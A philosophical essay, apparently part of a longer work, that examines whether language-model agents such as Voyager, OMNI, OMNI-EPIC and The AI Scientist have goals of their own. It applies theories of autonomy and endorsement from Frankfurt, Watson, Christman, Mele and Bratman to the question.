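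An experiment with synonyms shows most clearly how human interest can differ from what the learner needs. Zhang and colleagues added tasks that differed from existing ones only in wording, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring. Most people would agree, because anyone who can collect wood can gather it. But the learner knew no English and received each word as an unrelated symbol, so it had to discover separately what "gather" required. With GPT-3's labels it learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone. With an oracle that counted the synonyms as interesting, it learned 389. When Zhang and colleagues added a note to the prompt about the learner's lack of language, GPT-3 changed its labels and the learner reached 393.

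GPT-3's original labels were probably a fair prediction of human interest, but they were bad for this learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, make this criticism of OMNI in general. For them, whether something is interesting depends on how it relates to the learner's current state. They measure interest by compression, so an object is interesting to the extent that studying it can be expected to shorten the learner's description of everything it has encountered so far. They argue that OMNI in effect selects what a human would want to learn next, which may not suit an artificial learner with a different architecture and different knowledge. They also point out that language models have no special insight into what they themselves could still learn. In OMNI the model is a step further removed, because it judges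 on behalf of another network and has only a list of task names to go on.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, and that all kinds of general intelligence might eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting. A defender of OMNI could add that in people, too, there is no sharp distinction between predicting what others will find interesting and being interested oneself. A teenager may take up the guitar because she expects her friends to admire it, and then come to love playing.

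In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the learner's success rates, which tied the models' judgements more closely to the learner. Each model produced a plausible analysis of why the synonyms differed and relabelled them as interesting, without a human explaining the problem.

Even then, the model does not practise the task, and its parameters stay the same whether or not the learner succeeds. The teenager's prediction can turn into an interest because she plays the guitar herself. Learning progress does depend on the learner's state, but it can be as high for rearranging silverware as for learning something useful. A curious person's interest depends on both what the thing is and how much she is getting out of it, and OMNI handles these in separate components.

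### Where the agent ends

OMNI is a good case for asking where in a system goals are set, because its components are separate. Whether OMNI sets its own goals depends on which components we count as the agent.

The narrow answer is that the agent is the learner. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition supports this, since it makes the current task part of the state of the environment. The learner receives the task as an input, together with the picture of the game, and gets a reward for completing it. It can't propose or refuse a task. GPT-3 could be replaced with the hand-made oracle, or with a random choice among all tasks, without any change to the learner. On this view the learner is a pupil, and the word "mentor" in the BabyAI prompt accurately describes GPT-4.

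On the wide view, the agent is the whole loop, made up of the learner, its record of successes, the language model and the program that draws the next task. Once a run starts, no person chooses the tasks. What the learner masters changes GPT-3's input, which changes what the learner practises. We usually call a person's goals her own even though one part of her brain forms them and another moves her hands. Herrmann and Schmidhuber remark that even an ecosystem of agents evolving together can be viewed as "a single macro-agent". On the wide view, Zhang and colleagues' phrase about an AI selecting its own next task is correct.

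The wide answer makes it hard to say where the agent ends. If GPT-3 is part of the agent because it influences the tasks, then perhaps the people who wrote the task list and the prompt are too. A reasonable reply is to include only what responds to the learner during the run, which leaves the researchers out. GPT-3 does respond, but only by reading a list of names and returning labels, with its parameters fixed. Zhang and colleagues also saved its answers and reused them across runs, so for many of the labels the program looked up an earlier answer, perhaps about a different learner, instead of running the model.

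An intermediate position counts the learner, its success record and the learning-progress calculation as the agent, and GPT-3 as an outside adviser. The record belongs to this learner and changes with it, whereas thousands of other people were using the same GPT-3 at the time. On this view, OMNI resembles the teachable agents of Sigaud and colleagues, which generate goals internally while others influence how they do it. In the example with three tasks, the learner's progress favoured the first task over the third, and GPT-3 ruled out the second.

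The in-between position describes the main version of OMNI best, because it puts the boundary where the information specific to this learner ends. The code doesn't require this choice, and for predicting what the system will do next, it is more useful to study the whole loop. But treating the whole loop as the agent shows little about ownership, because that standard is too easy to meet. A school as a whole sets its own curriculum, but it doesn't follow that the pupils chose what they study.

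### OMNI-EPIC: writing the worlds as well as the tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without a fixed list of tasks. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 received the tasks that the learner could and couldn't do and proposed three more, with code to check whether the learner had completed them. When the learner could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick anything up, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and locating the coffee machine. The learner mastered 13 tasks with GPT-4's proposals, 2 when tasks were generated randomly and selected by learning progress, and none when they were only generated randomly. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-4's advantage, because randomly generated kitchen tasks are often extremely hard. One combined breaking an egg with slicing bread and moving a potato to the sink.

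The kitchen itself stayed fixed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write the surroundings too. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code". The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three that people wrote. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, both successes and failures.
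2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and not too hard.
3. A language model writes Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the world, gives the reward and determines when an attempt ends. If it fails to run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. A language model compares the new task with its closest relatives in the archive, and the program discards the task if the verdict is that it is not interesting.
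5. A simulated robot trains on the task. Separate code checks for success. If the robot fails, the language model revises the world a limited number of times before the task enters the archive as a failure.

Faldor and colleagues added the check in step 4 because the model that proposes a task is given only a small part of the archive. They compare the process to a researcher having an idea after reading a few papers and then searching the literature to find out whether it is new.

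In one run, the archive held a task about crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and another about a bridge with moving segments. The system proposed a rainbow bridge with both gaps and moving segments, and the robot learned to cross it, starting from the skills it had learned on the moving bridge. When the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The robot learned 16 of the tasks in that run and failed 6, and the check in step 4 rejected 1. The check may have rejected so few because the proposals were good, or because a language model is unlikely to rate another language model's idea as boring.

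Faldor and colleagues tested the value of the interest judgements by removing both the request for interesting tasks and the later check. The full system produced significantly more diverse tasks. It also scored higher on a count of tasks that were new, solved and interesting, but a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so we should expect a system that selects for a language model's approval to do better. The diversity measure places the tasks on a grid according to their text and code and counts the occupied cells. It is better evidence, though it doesn't measure whether the variety is interesting.

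OMNI-EPIC also considers whether the tasks were copied from the training data. This could not be ruled out, but an online search for the same environments found none. The paper suggests that the judgements might carry over to tasks unlike anything humans have made, once the archive is large enough to supply the context, and leaves that to future research. The rainbow bridge is a fair example of the system's results so far. The combination may be new, but the bridges, the gaps and the idea that a harder crossing is a better challenge are all familiar from video games.

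OMNI-EPIC also weakens the narrow view of the agent. OMNI trains one learner on many tasks, but OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task, usually starting from a copy of an earlier specialist. Only the loop as a whole, including its archive and language models, keeps taking up new tasks, so OMNI-EPIC can be called an open-ended agent only if the agent is taken to be that loop.

### Judges of interest in automated research

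By 2026, people were using the same arrangement to choose research projects. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. It closely resembles OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, which Jeff Clune, one of its developers, also worked on. In the version that starts from human-written code, a language model adds ideas to a growing archive and scores each one from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches the scientific literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

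Here language models propose the idea, rate it and carry it out. With no separate learner, there is no obvious place to draw the narrow boundary that made OMNI's goals external. People still guide the choice of idea. A user picks the subfield, and the prompt casts the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". For a test at a conference workshop, Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme, selected the most promising results by hand at each stage and submitted three papers, one of which scored above the average threshold for acceptance.

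The system judges finished papers by openly predicting whether human reviewers would accept them. Its automated reviewer follows the guidelines of a major conference, and Yamada and colleagues validated it by how well it matched human decisions to accept or reject. On papers from after its training data ended, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66 per cent. In an earlier experiment, two human committees that reviewed the same submissions agreed at the same rate.

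Some systems do not need a judge of what is interesting. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's program *autoresearch*, which tries a change to some training code and keeps it only if a given measure improves. Without outside direction, such a loop tends to settle into small refinements of whatever currently works best. To prevent this, the paper's own project, which studies walking robots, sends every decision about direction to a component that holds one researcher's taste. Unlike the millions of unnamed writers whose taste OMNI draws on, this researcher could be asked about their judgments.

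Gangloff (2026) notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that language models now most often decide whether a machine-generated mathematical result is interesting, and tests a judge explicitly asked to predict how significant working mathematicians would consider a theorem. The judge's advantage over simple measures, such as the length of the proof, came from having learned the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. That advantage presumably shrinks for an agent exploring where no canon exists yet. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) also report some evidence that judges favour the work of other language models over the questions that human experts prefer. If so, a system that uses one model to propose research and another to judge it could drift away from human interests without acquiring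 any of its own.

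## The argument from origin: can a goal learned from human text be one's own?

Voyager's preference for better tools, LMA3's idea of a tidy kitchen and OMNI's labels for boring tasks all depend on a sense of what is worth doing that a language model picked up from people's writing. It is natural to conclude that the resulting goals are borrowed. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Human text fixed the language model's sense of what is worth doing.
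2. If the standard by which an agent picks a goal comes wholly from others, the goal is not the agent's own.
3. So the goals that a language model picks are borrowed, and an agent that relies on the model for its goals has none of its own.

The argument from origin concerns the standard behind a goal, so it applies even if the model copied nothing. It implies that even Voyager's goal of making a copper sword was borrowed, because the pattern the goal extended came from people.

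### How much of the standard comes from people

LMA3's goal of a tidy kitchen supports the premise about human text fairly well. Colas and colleagues would probably accept most of that premise, since they wanted their agent to start from human goals and build on them. An earlier agent, *Imagine*, took a similar approach without a large language model. It learned descriptions of goals from a simulated partner and invented new goals by recombining those descriptions.

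Human text does not completely fix the standard by which a language model chooses goals. It contains facts as well as tastes, and the fact that a stone pickaxe can mine iron gives anyone who wants iron enough reason to make one. It also contains conflicting standards. Some Minecraft players race to finish the game, while others spend months building a cathedral, and a language model can propose goals that suit either. GPT-4 proposed upgrades rather than cathedrals largely because Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for better materials and prohibited building. The prompt is also human text, but its role means that the model's training did not set the standard alone.

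Some training also relies on something other than people's opinions. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on tasks that it wrote itself and that code checked. People chose this method, but whether an answer passes the check doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that the standard comes mostly from people, which is very likely true of Voyager and LMA3. The premise about ownership would then have to change to hold that a goal is not one's own if its standard comes *mostly* from others, and that would rule out many human goals.

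### The parity reply and the regress

The parity reply starts from the fact that people get their standards from others too. Colas and colleagues mention that we learn to clap our hands as encouragement. A girl who grows up in a family of doctors may learn from them that medicine is worth ten years of study, and nobody thinks her wish to be a doctor belongs to her parents for that reason alone. If her goal can be her own even though she learned to value it from her family, human origin alone can't make a language model's goals borrowed.

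The parity reply removes one reason for denying that the goals are the model's own, but it gives no reason for thinking that they are. Not every upbringing leaves a person's goals her own, either. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that children have a right to grow up with their options open. One of Feinberg's examples is a United States Supreme Court case about Amish parents who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. William Galston objected that families cannot help shaping their children. Murdoch answers that Feinberg never denied this, and that he considered such influence harmless as long as the child can still choose her own idea of a good life as an adult.

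A defender of the argument from origin might say that adults have gone over what they learned and kept some of it on their own judgement. But that judgement also came from somewhere. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, develops this point into a regress. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking. To be truly responsible for the action, she must be responsible for being that way, so she must have chosen it. But she can only choose in the light of some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values and ideals. To be responsible for P1, she must have chosen those principles in the light of earlier ones, P2, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything.

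Strawson is writing about responsibility so extreme that it would make sense for eternal punishment or reward to be just. The premise about ownership makes owning a goal just as demanding, though it sounds much more modest, because at least part of the standard must come from the agent herself. Suppose the doctors' daughter reconsiders at thirty and decides that helping patients matters more to her than her parents' approval. She decided by some standard, perhaps a concern for suffering that she learned at school or inherited, and the question about origin arises again for that standard.

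Randomness does not make a goal the agent's own either. Strawson argues that random factors cannot make a person responsible for how she is, because she is by definition not responsible for them. The same applies to the random draw that selects a language model's next words. A higher temperature might have given Voyager stranger goals, but they would not have been any more its own.

If "others" covers everything outside the agent, nobody has ever had a goal of their own. A defender of the argument could accept that, but then calling a language model's goals borrowed would not distinguish the model from a person.

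The best repair is to read "others" as "other people". Nobody teaches a baby to like sweet things, so a person's standards never come *wholly* from other people, and the regress does not start. A language model begins training as a network of random numbers, and nearly all the standards it later has come from what people wrote and chose. This version separates the two cases, but it needs a reason why a standard the girl got from her genes should be more her own than one she got from her grandmother, since she chose neither. *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen's thesis on whether people could design moral agents, quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who finds it hard to see any relevant difference between determination by nature and purposeful determination by another agent.

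One possible difference is that a grandmother has purposes and could shape a child to serve them. That is a reasonable worry about what she did and why, but it does not apply equally to everything the child learned from her.

Feinberg's account of self-creation shows how a standard can come from others and still become one's own. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) holds that nobody makes herself from nothing. To reflect is to test some convictions against others one already holds, so a person needs at least a rudimentary character before she can choose a new one. Other people have to implant some principles in her, especially the habit of self-criticism. Heredity and early surroundings give her a particular slant from the beginning. Each later self is the product of outside influences and an earlier, less formed self, whose share keeps growing. Feinberg therefore denies that there is a single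 moment when a child goes from having no part in her own shaping to being its only author. On this account, people own their standards to different degrees.

Feinberg also describes people who fall short. One buys green shirts because green is in fashion, although it makes him look ill, and can give no reason for his opinions except that other people hold them. Another seems independent but follows goals his parents instilled in childhood, which he cannot examine without guilt. Feinberg says this man has a "psychological gyroscope".

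GPT-4 did better than the man in the green shirt because it gave a reason for the stone pickaxe, although the prompt required one. The gyroscope is a closer match, because nothing that happened to Voyager could change the model's standing sense of what is worth doing. An argument against upgrading would affect GPT-4 only while that argument was in the prompt. Feinberg holds that a person is authentic to the extent that she can and does revise her convictions for reasons of her own. Voyager does badly by that test because its standards stay fixed, and it would do just as badly if they had not come from human text.

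Strawson also remarks that a desire can feel foreign to a person only against a background of traits that don't. So we could tell a person's own goals from foreign ones by comparing them with her other traits, even if she created none of those traits herself. Harry Frankfurt took this idea furthest, holding that how a person came by a desire makes no difference if she is wholeheartedly behind it. John Christman and Alfred Mele disagree, arguing that a goal's history can prevent it from being her own, though a history that involves other people usually does not.

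### Christman: would the agent have resisted?

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the admission that no person is self-made and asks when her values deserve to count as hers anyway. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the answer as a list of conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
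- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose the doctors' daughter learns at 25 that her parents praised her only when she talked about medicine. Her wish to be a doctor passes the test if she thinks this over, finds it a little sad and would not have resisted it, but fails if she is appalled and would have resisted at the time. Her calm does not count if it is due only to hypnosis.

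Christman explains in his notes why he does not simply ask whether a person's desires fit together. Brainwashers could condition someone so thoroughly that she developed her whole life along their lines, and he writes that "An entire life can be 'coherently' manipulated". He objects similarly to Robert Young's proposal that a desire is autonomous if we could still identify with it after learning how we acquired it, because fierce enough conditioning could produce that identification too.

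In later work, Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if they reflected on how it came about. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers this attention to a person's history a crucial advance on earlier theories. Christman also does not exclude values because of their content. On his view, a soldier can autonomously hold a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience, an example given in a review of his book *The Politics of Persons*. By the same reasoning, a language model's training to follow instructions would not by itself disqualify its goals.

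### Mele: values that bypass a person's judgement

Gudmunsen retells Mele's best-known case, from a 1995 book. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard and loves it. Beth, also a philosopher, works less and enjoys a varied life. Their dean fails to persuade Beth to change, so he hires scientists who alter her psychology overnight until her values match Ann's. Beth wakes up surprised but fully endorses her new way of life.

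Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth, to a significant extent, is not. Since they are now alike inside, the difference must lie in how each came to be that way. The scientists went around Beth's capacity to weigh reasons, which philosophers call bypassing. Frankfurt's view implies that Beth is as responsible as Ann, and Gudmunsen quotes the philosopher Michael McKenna, who calls that kind of claim "jarring".

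Ann also got her values from somewhere, perhaps from strict parents, but Mele does not count that against her. The disqualifying history he describes is narrow. In *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025), he repeats that an agent is not responsible for an action if three conditions hold. First, for years his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and he was responsible for having those values. Second, manipulators then suddenly and radically changed those values without his consent. Third, as a result, he either cannot bring himself to do otherwise or could do so only because of the implanted values.

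An agent with a different history may still fail to be responsible for some other reason, but Mele does not think an agent needs any particular history, or any history at all. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and a robust ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he thinks she could hold her values autonomously from her first moment. A newly released language model is more like Athena than like a child, because it also starts with a great deal in place. The comparison is weaker when it comes to shedding values. GPT-4 could decline to act on a value in a given answer, but it could not remove that value from its parameters.

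### Pretraining, post-training and the system prompt

The two accounts give different results at different stages, so it makes little sense to ask about "training" as a whole.

Before pretraining, a language model is a network of random numbers that evaluates nothing. Pretraining can't bypass its judgement or erase its earlier values, because it has neither. Infants are similar in this respect. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, a discussion of a later book by Mele, argues that his historical requirement for developed agents needs a nonhistorical theory for toddlers alongside it. If a toddler's first values are hers, that must be because of what she is like now. By the same reasoning, pretraining on human text would count neither for nor against a model's goals being its own.

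Designed agents don't have an earlier self to bypass either, which complicates the argument. In another of Mele's cases, a being called Diana assembles a human zygote, knowing from the laws of nature that the resulting man, Ernie, will in thirty years judge it best to do a particular thing. Ernie deliberates rationally all his life, yet many people feel that Diana's plan makes him unfree. Gudmunsen uses this case to examine the Design Hypothesis, that designing an agent undermines its autonomy. On his account, building an artificial system is clearly design because it gives the system its only function, while altering a single gene to protect someone from cancer is not, because it explains little of what she later does. He nonetheless argues that the hypothesis is false and that some designed agents can be autonomous.

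Pretraining also differs from Diana's plan. She aimed at one outcome and could deduce that it would happen. The people who pretrained GPT-4 aimed to predict text well in general, and the players who wrote Minecraft guides had no plans for Voyager.

Christman's conditions are hard to apply to pretraining because no one existed beforehand who could have attended to the process or resisted it. We could describe the process to the finished model and ask whether it would have resisted, but its answer would be a product of the same process. This is an extreme case of Christman's worry about a coherently manipulated life. His condition about inhibited reflection doesn't solve the problem, because pretraining created the model's capacity for reflection and can hardly have inhibited it. So pretraining doesn't clearly violate any of Christman's conditions, but this gives us little reason to think the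 model's goals are its own.

A model has no memory of pretraining and can't find out which texts gave it a particular preference, so someone might object that it knows too little about itself to reflect on its history. But few people could say why they like the music they do, and Christman admits in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that accounts like his appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

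Before post-training, a model can already assess a goal sensibly, but it isn't clear that it does so from any standpoint of its own, since it will continue a miser's diary as readily as a monk's. If a pretrained model has no settled values, post-training is more like the first forming of a character than like what happened to Beth, who had a way of life that the scientists destroyed.

If it does have some, post-training could bypass them, because it adjusts the parameters directly, regardless of what the model would have written about the change. In one method, the model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the developer trains it on the revised answers. This at least uses the model's ability to evaluate, although the developer wrote the principles. Consent might also matter. A woman who pays a hypnotist to rid her of a craving for cigarettes has arranged the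 bypassing herself, and the result seems to be hers. A developer could ask a model before retraining it, but the answer would depend on the previous round of training.

A closer match to Beth would be a finished assistant, with a stable habit of giving frank advice, that a company retrains overnight to push a product. Mele's strict formulation would not cover even this case, because it requires that the victim was responsible for having the old values, and the assistant was not. But most people would presumably judge the assistant's case as they judge Beth's, provided they think the assistant had values to lose.

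An agent can still be responsible for what he does after someone implants an attitude in him. Mele describes Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny that Phil is responsible for the good deed. Likewise, if post-training had only taught GPT-4 to state its proposals briefly, the preference for stone tools would have stayed the same.

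A system prompt contains standing instructions that an application's builder places before all the model's other input. Voyager's directives work this way. Such instructions don't change the model's parameters, so they don't implant lasting values. The model can evaluate them with whatever capacity it has, and assistants do refuse some instructions. The system prompt is also the only one of these influences whose wording is in the model's context when it picks a goal.

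So the system prompt passes the historical tests most easily, yet few people would call "discover as many diverse things as possible" GPT-4's own goal. The goal came from the prompt and would presumably disappear if someone deleted the prompt. Similarly, an employee can read an assignment, find nothing wrong with it and carry it out without making it her own. Christman and Mele explain how a goal's history can prevent it from being someone's own, but a goal needs more than an acceptable history to belong to someone.

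A prompt can also give a model false information. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* assumes that an autonomous individual must be fairly good at learning the relevant facts about her situation and able to make up her mind independently. Voyager's program lists every failed task as too hard, so GPT-4 may drop a goal for a false reason.

This distortion is mild, though, and may not matter much. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes Mele's example of Carl, who has given up snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one extra urge to snack each day. He can always resist it, but gives in about 5 per cent of the time. It seems implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from the messages. If GPT-4 could disregard the "too hard" label when other information in the prompt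 contradicted it, the choice of task would be about as much its own as before. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by leaving the false label in place and adding the true cause of each failure.

### Where the comparison with a child breaks down

A child gets hungry, tired and bored without being taught to, and she has a temperament that a learned goal may or may not suit. She can therefore test the goal against feelings that her teachers did not supply. The doctors' daughter may discover that she can't bear hospitals, whereas LMA3's agent can't discover that it dislikes cooking. *Desire homuncularism* distinguishes systems that really care about their goals, and so plausibly have interests, from systems that are indifferent to their goals and are more like tools. Voyager looks like a tool in this sense, since nothing in the game is good or bad for it apart from the tasks it receives.

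The girl didn't choose her feelings, as a defender of parity can point out, but they still give her a check that doesn't depend on her teachers. A better argument for parity is that an artificial agent can have independent checks too. OMNI's learner, for instance, has its own record of success and failure. But that record can't show whether a task was worth getting better at, so the girl's feelings remain a real difference between her and the agent.

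Children also have continuing lives, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) build a theory of agency on this in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They consider an agent's actions authentic when they relate back to what that individual system has experienced and learned over time. A cat that has developed a liking for pushing glasses off tables acts authentically when it pushes one off. A single-celled organism that reacts to light does not, because its reaction seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents and suggested that adding a memory and tools might help them become agents.

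Voyager has some of both. Its wooden pickaxe and its list of finished tasks belong to one run of the program and affect what it does next, like the cat's experience. Its preference for upgrading is closer to the reaction to light, because any copy of the same GPT-4 would show it given the same prompt.

A continuing life also lets someone come to value what she at first only imitates. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a paradox from Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already was. If they don't, the change was not her doing. Callard's solution is that a person's earlier efforts can depend on the value she is trying to acquire. A beginner at the piano can practise for the sake of a love of music that she doesn't fully have yet. Voyager keeps a record of finished tasks, but this is not an attempt to care more about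 Minecraft.

A defender of parity can reply by citing Athena, who needs no past at all, or Mele's "minutelings", cloned bodies that receive a copy of a normal adult's psychology and live for at most a minute. Mele takes no stand on whether a minuteling is responsible for the one decision it makes. A single call to GPT-4 is like a minuteling in some ways, and if Mele is right to be undecided, the lack of a continuing life doesn't settle the question. But a minuteling's values come from an adult who had years to revise them.

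The last difference is the power to resist others' wills. Garnett's *The Autonomous Life* proposes that a person is autonomous simply to the extent that others find it difficult to subject her to their wills. On this view, the origin of a goal hardly matters. Pretraining threatens a model's autonomy fairly little, because millions of writers with conflicting aims don't amount to a single will. Post-training and the system prompt threaten it more, because developers use them to make a model do what a particular company or user wants.

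The defender can say that small children cannot resist either. An infant learns her parents' language and habits without any say, and Feinberg points out that others have to implant the ability to criticise what one has learned. An assistant that refuses some instructions got its ability to refuse from a developer in much the same way. This is a good reply about where the ability comes from, but a developer can remove an assistant's ability to resist in the next round of training, whereas a child's grows until her parents can no longer take it back.

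## The argument from endorsement: does anything in the agent stand behind the goal?

A goal needs more than an acceptable history to be a person's own. Some philosophers think it is hers because she endorses it, and that how she acquired it matters much less. If they are right, a language model agent could own its goals even though they come from humans. But it would need a point of view from which to endorse them, and it may not have one.

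### Wanting to have a desire

Frankfurt's version comes from his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves her to act, and says she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. A physician who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition.

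Frankfurt then compares two addicts who always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that the craving is a force other than his own, even though it is one of his desires. Frankfurt calls the other a wanton. He may also have both desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt counts all very young children and non-human animals with desires as wantons.

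A wanton can plan in great detail how to get the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by the craving. So GPT-4's sensible reasoning about stone pickaxes does little to show endorsement on Frankfurt's account, because it concerned how to advance a goal that the prompt had supplied. But Frankfurt's standard is not morally demanding. He allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake.

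The standard objection is that a second-order desire is only another desire. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asks why a person couldn't also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. If she wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one, she has two competing desires, and nothing explains why the second is more her own than the first. A third-order desire would only add another competing desire.

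Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He describes a man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. Because this commitment is decisive, no question about higher-order desires remains for the man to answer. Watson calls this arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. He adds that if the commitment is what makes the desire the man's own, then the hierarchy of desires is not. According to *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction instead, meaning that a person's motives provoke no restlessness or resistance in her. Satisfaction stops the regress because the absence of restlessness and resistance needs no further attitude to support it.

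Frankfurt's account makes endorsement too easy for machines. It treats an agent as satisfied with a goal if the agent is not restless about it, and a thermostat is never restless about its target temperature. Satisfaction is only meaningful in an agent that could have been dissatisfied. So the account suggests checking whether a language-model agent can reject its overarching goal, and whether it would then act differently.

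### Valuing a course of action

Watson thinks Frankfurt was wrong to look for endorsement in people's attitudes toward their own desires. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they prefer, and they often come to value something they had not wanted before. For Watson, the important distinction is between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see no value in doing it.

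This difference does not show up in the content of a goal. A person can want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys food or because she thinks she ought to be well nourished. To know whether the want expresses her values, we need to know why she has it. Similarly, Voyager's task "craft one stone pickaxe" would read the same whether or not anything valued the goal.

Watson defines a person's valuational system as the considerations that combine with her factual beliefs to produce her judgements about what is best to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the two agree. He takes her values to be the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good and defensible life.

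Watson also separates values from habits of upbringing. Someone raised to think divorce wicked may still feel averse to it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married, and may even express the aversion in moral language. He says that wanting something as a result of acculturation is not enough to value it. Similarly, a language model that talks fluently about what is worthwhile may be repeating evaluative language without any judgement behind it.

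The regress seems to threaten this account as well, since someone could ask what makes her values hers. Watson answers that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, so she can't reject all of them at once. Sarah Buss has argued that theories of endorsement face a vicious regress, confuse autonomous action with action as such, and misclassify cases. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Watson's version against Buss.

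Another objection is that people sometimes embrace things they don't judge best. A woman may spend every weekend on a game she considers a waste of time and feel that the game is more truly hers than the worthwhile reading she neglects. A defender of Watson can ask what she would say on calm reflection. If she would defend having some silly fun, then she values the game after all. Otherwise, it's less clear that the game is hers. This reply handles many cases, but probably not that of someone who cheerfully admits that she can't defend what she loves.

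In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson also points out that the conditioned citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* could have second-order volitions that work perfectly, and he concedes that this is equally a problem for his own account. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts responses to the regress into structural ones, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, and procedural ones, such as Christman's and Mele's. The procedural theories have an answer to the *Brave New World* case because they consider how a person's attitudes developed.

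Watson's account suggests checking whether a language-model agent revises a goal for a reason. A good argument against the goal should change what the agent does, but mere pressure or an equally long passage of irrelevant text should not.

### Keeping to a plan

Someone could sincerely endorse one goal every morning and a different one every afternoon. Michael Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) addresses this by treating people as planners, whose plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means and rule out options that don't fit. At any one time, a person governs herself if a reasonably coherent standpoint guides her choices. For her to govern herself over a longer period, her standpoints at different times must also be connected in the way that plans connect them.

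These connections can survive a lot of change. A student may switch from criminal law to tort law while keeping her plan to earn a law degree, and if she has learned something that conclusively favours tort law, sticking to criminal law would be stubborn. Bratman contrasts this with Sartre's case of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and goes, although neither choice ever seemed clearly better. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself each time. But by switching, he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

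Why should an earlier decision count for anything if a person has no better reason to stay than to go? Bratman's first answer appeals to the function of plans, but he admits that it is inconclusive. A critic can say that plans serve only to hold a person steady while she still thinks the reasons strongly favour them. So Bratman compares a person at different times with several people acting together.

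Bratman's example is someone who decides in advance how to handle certain questions in an evening interview, when she expects to be short of time. She intends to act that evening through a later intention that grows out of her present one. In the evening she fills in the details to fit what she decided, and sees herself as following through. Her earlier and later intentions interlock much like those of two people painting a house together. Bratman does not call this a bargain, because her earlier self won't be around to respond if her later self breaks it. The comparison explains why we value continuity, though a person who doesn't mind acting alone in this sense may still not care about it.

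Bratman's account suggests checking whether an agent keeps a goal across sessions, and why. A session is one stretch of activity, after which a language model retains nothing unless the scaffold saves it. Keeping a goal is not enough to show that the agent stands behind it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens, and Bratman counts this as managing himself successfully over time but not as governing himself. A control loop that pastes the same goal into every prompt is rather like the ropes, because it can keep the agent pursuing the goal whether or not the agent endorses it.

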